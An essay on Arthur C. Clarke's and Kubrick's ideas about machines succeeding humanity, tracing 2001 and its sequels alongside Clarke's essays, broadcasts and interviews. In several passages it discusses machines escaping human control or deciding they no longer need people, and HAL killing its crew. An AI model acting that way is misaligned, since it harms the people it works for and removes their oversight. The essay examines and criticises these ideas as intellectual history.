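Aoto (2017), in *The Ascent of Man*, reads Kubrick's film as a plainly optimistic allegory and attributes its optimism to Kubrick's faith in technology and the mood of 1960s America. This reading is easier to defend for the film than for the novel, because the film ends with no bombs going off and the child simply looking at the Earth. In the novel, help comes from a being who is no longer quite human and has no plan.

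### What becomes of Bowman and HAL

*2010* shows that humanity has survived and can send another expedition. Bowman no longer needs the baby's body. HAL's designer has repaired it, but it remains aboard *Discovery* and faces destruction as the monoliths turn Jupiter into a small star. Bowman rescues HAL's mind, and the two continue together without bodies. HAL was never flesh, but it follows the second half of the three-stage sequence more closely than Bowman does because it goes from machine to bodiless mind.

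In the third sequel, people find and revive the frozen body of Frank Poole, the astronaut HAL killed. In March 1965 Clarke had been "fighting hard" to stop Kubrick from bringing Poole back from the dead, but he slowly came to accept the idea. The revived Poole meets a being he calls Halman, which according to Kirkus Reviews' *3001* is the Star Child fused with a copy of HAL. This makes the question of identity even harder, because two minds have become one and at least one of them was a copy.

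Halman lives inside a monolith, in effect as a program running on it. In *3001* the monolith receives orders to exterminate humanity, and millions of monoliths form screens to block the Sun's light and heat. They disintegrate because Halman has already infected the first of them with a computer virus. Halman escapes by uploading itself to a one-petabyte storage device, but the virus has infected Halman too, and scientists seal the device in a vault. The monoliths' makers will not decide humanity's fate until "the Last Days", so the judgement Clarke imagined in 1970 is only postponed.

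Bowman's story is hard to reconcile with the idea that minds progress from machinery to energy. He went from flesh to something close to a bodiless mind, then into a monolith and finally a storage device. A mind free of matter would need neither, and a computer virus could not infect it.

The sequence still holds if Bowman never completed the last step. He still needed matter in the 1968 novel, and in *3001* Clarke reserves "pure energy" for the Firstborn, who would then be the only beings in the series known to have passed through all three stages in order. Clarke may instead have changed his mind about Bowman, or just wanted a better plot. He had already warned readers in his note to *2061* that the books were variations on a theme and not one continuous history. *3001* is therefore weak evidence of what he meant in 1968, but by 1997 he was evidently willing to put a bodiless mind back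 into a machine.

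## What Clarke said about intelligent machines outside the novel

We cannot tell from chapter 37 alone what Clarke believed, because a novelist can give his narrator opinions he does not hold. But Clarke also wrote and spoke about intelligent machines in his own name from 1961 until 2003, mostly defending the successor view, in which machines take over from humanity as humans took over from the man-apes.

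### "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke made his fullest case in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book that grew out of essays for *Playboy*. The chapter begins with a primate picking up sticks and stones, much as Moon-Watcher does. Clarke argues that tools favoured primates that stood upright and had skilful hands, and made large canine teeth unnecessary. Over time, tool use produced human beings, and the man-apes died out. He concludes that "tools invented man". That order of events now looks less certain, because footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human relatives walked upright about 3.6 million years ago, some 300,000 years before the oldest stone tools yet found.

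Clarke saw the computer as the next such tool. Sticks and stones had turned their users into a new species, but he thought the computer was itself the new species, and he predicted, "To put it bluntly and brutally, the machine is going to take over."

He thought machines would win partly because flesh is a poor material. The eye is a camera made of water and jelly, sharp only at the centre of its view and blind to infrared and ultraviolet. Neurons are slow and bulky. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient, and Clarke thought a computer as powerful as a brain might fit in a matchbox.

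Clarke disagrees with the many people who replied that a machine can only do what its designers tell it to do, and he thinks this would be little comfort even if it were true. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who pointed out that people might not understand a machine's decisions until long after it was too late to object. A machine less intelligent than its makers could therefore escape their control by being faster.

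The conditions in space strengthen Clarke's case. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he writes, the part where people can live without protection would be about as big as an atom. Machines can stand extreme heat, cold and pressure, and they can endure voyages that last centuries. He concludes that only "creatures of metal and plastic" will ever really conquer space. In chapter 37 of the novel, the Firstborn get new bodies made of the same two materials.

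Clarke isn't worried about any of this. He expects a brief golden age of partnership, and he dismisses the idea of hostile machines as a projection of human aggression, because he thinks more intelligent beings are more cooperative. He offers no evidence for that, and one of his own examples counts against it. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet* (1968), an essay about first contact, he complains that people are exterminating the blue whale out of "greed and folly". HAL is also a problem for his claim, since it kills four of *Discovery*'s crew despite bearing them no malice.

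Clarke also thinks humanity's end is nothing to regret, since no individual lives for ever and he sees no reason why a species should. This is a fair reason to accept that humanity will end one day, but not to welcome the end or bring it forward, just as people who know they will die still object to being killed.

### The BBC broadcast of 1964

Clarke briefly described the future of intelligent machines on the BBC science series *Horizon* in September 1964. He and Kubrick had started work on *2001* that May (Dangerous Minds, *Predictions about the year 2000 by Arthur C. Clarke from 1964*). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, transcribes the main passage, in which Clarke predicts that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future will be machines. He calls the computers of 1964 "complete morons", but says computers will start to think within a generation and eventually outthink their makers.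 He says biological evolution is nearly over, and mechanical evolution will be thousands of times faster. He doesn't find this depressing, and thinks people should consider it "a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things". O'Toole notes that some people now find these remarks threatening because AI has continued to advance.

Clarke also used the image of a stepping stone in chapter 32 of the novel, but there the robot body is a stepping stone too, on the way to "spirit". In the broadcast, only humans are stepping stones, and Clarke does not suggest that anything will supersede the machines.

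### "The Mind of the Machine"

*The Mind of the Machine* appeared in *Playboy* in December 1968, five months after the novel. Clarke starts from the brain this time and leaves out the man-apes. He considers the brain a machine already, so he reasons that engineers should be able to build a better one, just as they built aircraft that fly better than birds.

Clarke expects progress to be sudden. Once machines are intelligent they will improve themselves, and a generation of computers may last only a few months, so "ultraintelligent" machines will soon replace merely intelligent ones. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who called such a machine the last invention people need ever make. Good also compared building one to playing with fire, which once helped humans keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answers that this time "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened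 to them."

That is much less serene than the 1962 chapter. Clarke also quotes the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who left open whether people could keep control of such machines, or would even want to. Clarke urges his readers to decide what human life is for "while we still have some control over the rules", because in a few years it will be too late. But he has no plan for keeping control. His main practical proposal is to educate everyone to the level of the average college graduate within fifty years, so that people can cope when there is no work left for them.

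He then describes a comfortable but diminished human future, in which perhaps a million people wander a planet that has largely gone back to wilderness. The machines pursue their own culture under the sea or in orbit. He thinks this could be stable for centuries. Eventually the machines may leave for the galaxy and hand the solar system back to their makers, or they may become something like a god. Perhaps, he writes, the human role is not to worship God "but to create him", and after that it will be time to play.

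In "The Mind of the Machine", nobody joins a machine or moves into one, and Clarke describes no stage beyond machines. Anyone who read only this essay would conclude that he thought the evolution of mind ends with machines.

### Replacement or transfer?

In the essays, machines mostly replace humans, while in the novel the same minds move into new bodies. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time. Clarke talks about privilege and Neanderthals to console people who are about to be replaced. The Firstborn need no consolation because they get the better bodies themselves.

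The two ideas appear close together in *Profiles of the Future*, however. "Brain and Body", the chapter just before "The Obsolescence of Man", is about transfer. Clarke suggests that a person whose body is failing could replace it with a machine, and that this "may represent the next stage of evolution". The brain would connect by radio to sense organs anywhere on Earth, and people who had made the change would pity those still living in flesh. He then quotes his own novel *The City and the Stars* on storing a whole person as information. He thus describes both steps of the Firstborn's first move, transferring brains and then thoughts alone, within a few pages of each other.

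"The Obsolescence of Man" also involves some transfer of minds into machines. Clarke imagines people who link themselves to machines so closely that they can "become a spaceship", as the Machine-entities do in chapter 37. The essay came first, since Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, records that the media theorist McLuhan quoted Clarke's sentence about this in December 1965, a month before Clarke finished his first draft of the novel's last chapters.

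Clarke doubts that such a partnership can last, and expects the organic part to become a hindrance that must be discarded. He doesn't explain what happens then to the person. The essay fits two readings. The mind may already have spread into the machine and survive there, as in the story of the Firstborn, or it may die with the flesh, in which case the machine has gradually replaced the person.

He may not have felt any need to choose. In his introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, he warns that many of the book's ideas contradict each other, because he has described each possibility as if the alternatives did not exist. Even in the novel, transfer comes too late for some. Chapter 37 ends with the Firstborn watching over experiments that "their ancestors had started". The crew who visited Africa were mortal, and they presumably died before anyone knew how to transfer a mind.

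### Does anything come after machines?

Clarke describes a stage after machine intelligence in only one of the essays, "The Obsolescence of Man", and only in passing. He writes that intelligence can arise only from life but may then discard it, and that perhaps later, "as the mystics have suggested, it may also discard matter". He immediately drops the subject as too speculative for an unimaginative person like himself, which is surely a joke. The mystical biologists in chapter 32 of the novel have the same idea. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, gives the 1999 text of the book containing the essay, with notes on what Clarke had changed since 1962. He lists no change to the sentence about discarding matter, so it was probably in print before Clarke met Kubrick.

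Clarke was bolder in conversation. In a 1968 interview with Pacifica Radio, quoted in Benningfield's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he calls organic beings "an intermediate stage". He says ultraintelligent machines may supersede them, and the machines in turn "may be superseded by perhaps pure energy, or spirit". These are the novel's three stages in the same order, offered as a forecast about the real world. But "supersede" suggests that each kind of being replaces the last, whereas in the novel the same beings pass through all three stages.

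The clearest link to the novel came four years later, in *At the Interface* (1972), a *Playboy* conversation between Clarke and Alan Watts, a popular writer on Zen Buddhism. Clarke says that the place of mechanical intelligence in evolution is one of the themes of *2001*, and that he has argued elsewhere for electronic intelligence as the next step. He sees humans as a transitional stage. He expects the first electronic minds to be made of matter, with printed circuits and wires, but says that "ultimately we may get away from that into pure energy fields". The word "we" is curious, since he soon returns to electronic beings that supersede humanity, and compares these beings to children.

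Watts raised the good objection that people always feel there is "no one at home in a machine". If that feeling is right, a galaxy of machines would be the end of mind and not a stage in its evolution. Clarke had argued that electronic minds could be as varied and unpredictable as living ones, but he did not answer Watts's objection.

Clarke said both before and after the novel that something might follow the machines, but he never argued for it. He spends many pages on why machines will surpass people and gives only about a sentence each time to what might surpass machines, always qualified with "perhaps" or "may". In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, from January 1968, he lists gaseous and electronic aliens among "far-out speculations" that he does not take very seriously, and adds that there may well be millions of humanoid races. The novel, published six months later, is about aliens who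 had been electronic and had moved beyond that form.

Clarke's view changed little with age. In the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future* he kept the argument, but conceded in a postscript that a computer like HAL had proved far harder to build than the enthusiasts had imagined. In *Tomorrow's Explorers* (2003), his introduction to a book of photographs taken by space probes, he summarized the theory by saying that "tools invented man, who invented new tools, which replaced him". He also added new evidence: dogs and chimpanzees flew in space before people did, and between the last Moon landing in 1972 and the time he was writing, only machines had left Earth orbit. He thought this was too remarkable to be a coincidence. A more mundane explanation is that engineers test dangerous vehicles on animals first, and that probes are cheaper than astronauts.

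Clarke reuses much of "The Obsolescence of Man" in this piece, including the remark that intelligence may learn to do without life. He leaves out the line that followed it, about discarding matter. Instead, the machines head off into intergalactic space.

### Was it Kubrick's idea?

Kubrick described the same sequence in print before the novel came out. He told Kloman in *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?* (*The New York Times*, April 14, 1968) that it was "generally thought" an advanced species would become part animal and part machine, then all machine, and "eventually, perhaps, pure energy". In grander language, he told *Playboy* (1968) that biological species are "fragile shells for the mind", which may turn into "immortal machine entities" and finally emerge from "the chrysalis of matter" as energy and spirit.

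The resemblance to chapter 37 puzzled some readers. In a 2001 mailing-list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney said he had always assumed the novel's version was Clarke's, since the words "drip with his style and conceptual outlook". He found it odd that Kubrick would present them as his own, but allowed that the two men might have worked out the idea together.

The dates suggest that the idea came from Clarke, who had published the move from brain to machine, and the hint about discarding matter, two years before he met Kubrick. Kubrick had also gone through the manuscript of the novel line by line, so he knew the passage well when he gave these interviews. Kubrick brought the subject to the project. He told Kohler, another interviewer, that advanced extraterrestrial civilization was his "central interest", and that he had picked Clarke to help him build a story around it.

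Still, Kubrick had some excuse for calling the idea generally held. Jim Fehlinger, replying to Finney, quoted a 1963 episode of the TV series *The Outer Limits* in which a character expects the mind to "cast off the hamperings of the flesh" and become pure thought. Bernal published his version in 1929. Neither Clarke nor Kubrick invented the sequence, and either could have come across it without the other.

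Clarke and Kubrick differed about the machine stage. In 1962, Clarke thought the idea of machines hostile to man too absurd to be worth refuting. Open Culture's *In 1968 Stanley Kubrick Makes Some Wild Predictions for the Year 2001* (2014) quotes Kubrick speculating that a "robot-computer subculture" might one day decide it no longer needed man.

### Postbiological aliens

Some researchers have since defended part of the sequence as a serious claim about the universe. The best known is Steven J. Dick, a historian of astronomy who became NASA's chief historian. In a 2003 paper, "Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI", he argues that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if other civilizations exist, most are probably far older than ours. Over such long periods, culture and technology change a species much faster than its genes do. Dick's Intelligence Principle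 holds that societies will improve their intelligence whenever they can, because knowledge and intelligence are the main forces driving cultural evolution. Artificial intelligence is a likely way to do this. He concludes that most intelligent beings may be postbiological, meaning no longer made of flesh, and that astronomers who look only at Earth-like planets may be looking in the wrong places.

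The SETI Institute argues that humans seem likely to build generally intelligent machines within a century or two of inventing radio, and that other technological societies probably do something similar. "We are engineering our successors," the institute writes. Clarke held this view of humans in 1962, and the institute extends it to other societies.

Both arguments are weak because they generalize from one civilization, whose development is still unfinished. We have found no aliens to test them against. The newly discovered pulsars, which Kubrick thought in 1968 might be alien transmitters, turned out to be spinning neutron stars. Neither argument goes beyond the machine stage. Dick's case works equally well whether minds transfer into machines or machines replace them, and it doesn't require anyone to become pure energy.

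### The objection to evolution as a ladder

Clarke talks about the "next stage" of evolution and "higher things", as though species were climbing a ladder. Most evolutionary biologists reject that picture. Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), described the history of life as a branching bush, heavily pruned by luck, and argued that if life started again, it would almost certainly not produce humans. George Gaylord Simpson had used similar reasoning in 1964 to argue that humanoid aliens are very unlikely.

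Clarke's favourite example illustrates the problem. In the 1964 broadcast he says that modern humans superseded the Neanderthals and the Cro-Magnons. But the Cro-Magnons were early members of our own species, and the Neanderthals were a closely related branch that died out, with brains as large as ours. Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

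He also had doubts about the human stage in the evolution of mind. He told Watts that intelligence might be an accident like the armour of the dinosaurs, which "ultimately dooms its possessors to extinction". Sharks and cockroaches have done very well without much intelligence. This was one reason he so wanted to find aliens, since a signal from an older civilization would be the first evidence that intelligence helps a species survive.

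Clarke can partly answer Gould and Simpson, because they were writing about natural selection and his machines come from engineers, who have goals. Beings that design their own successors can aim at something and get steadily closer to it. But the sequence then depends on what they want, and there is no reason why every species should want the same thing; some might prefer to stay as they are. Clarke gives an example in "The Mind of the Machine", where he recommends studying the Amish of Pennsylvania, who turned down much of the technology around them and still prospered.
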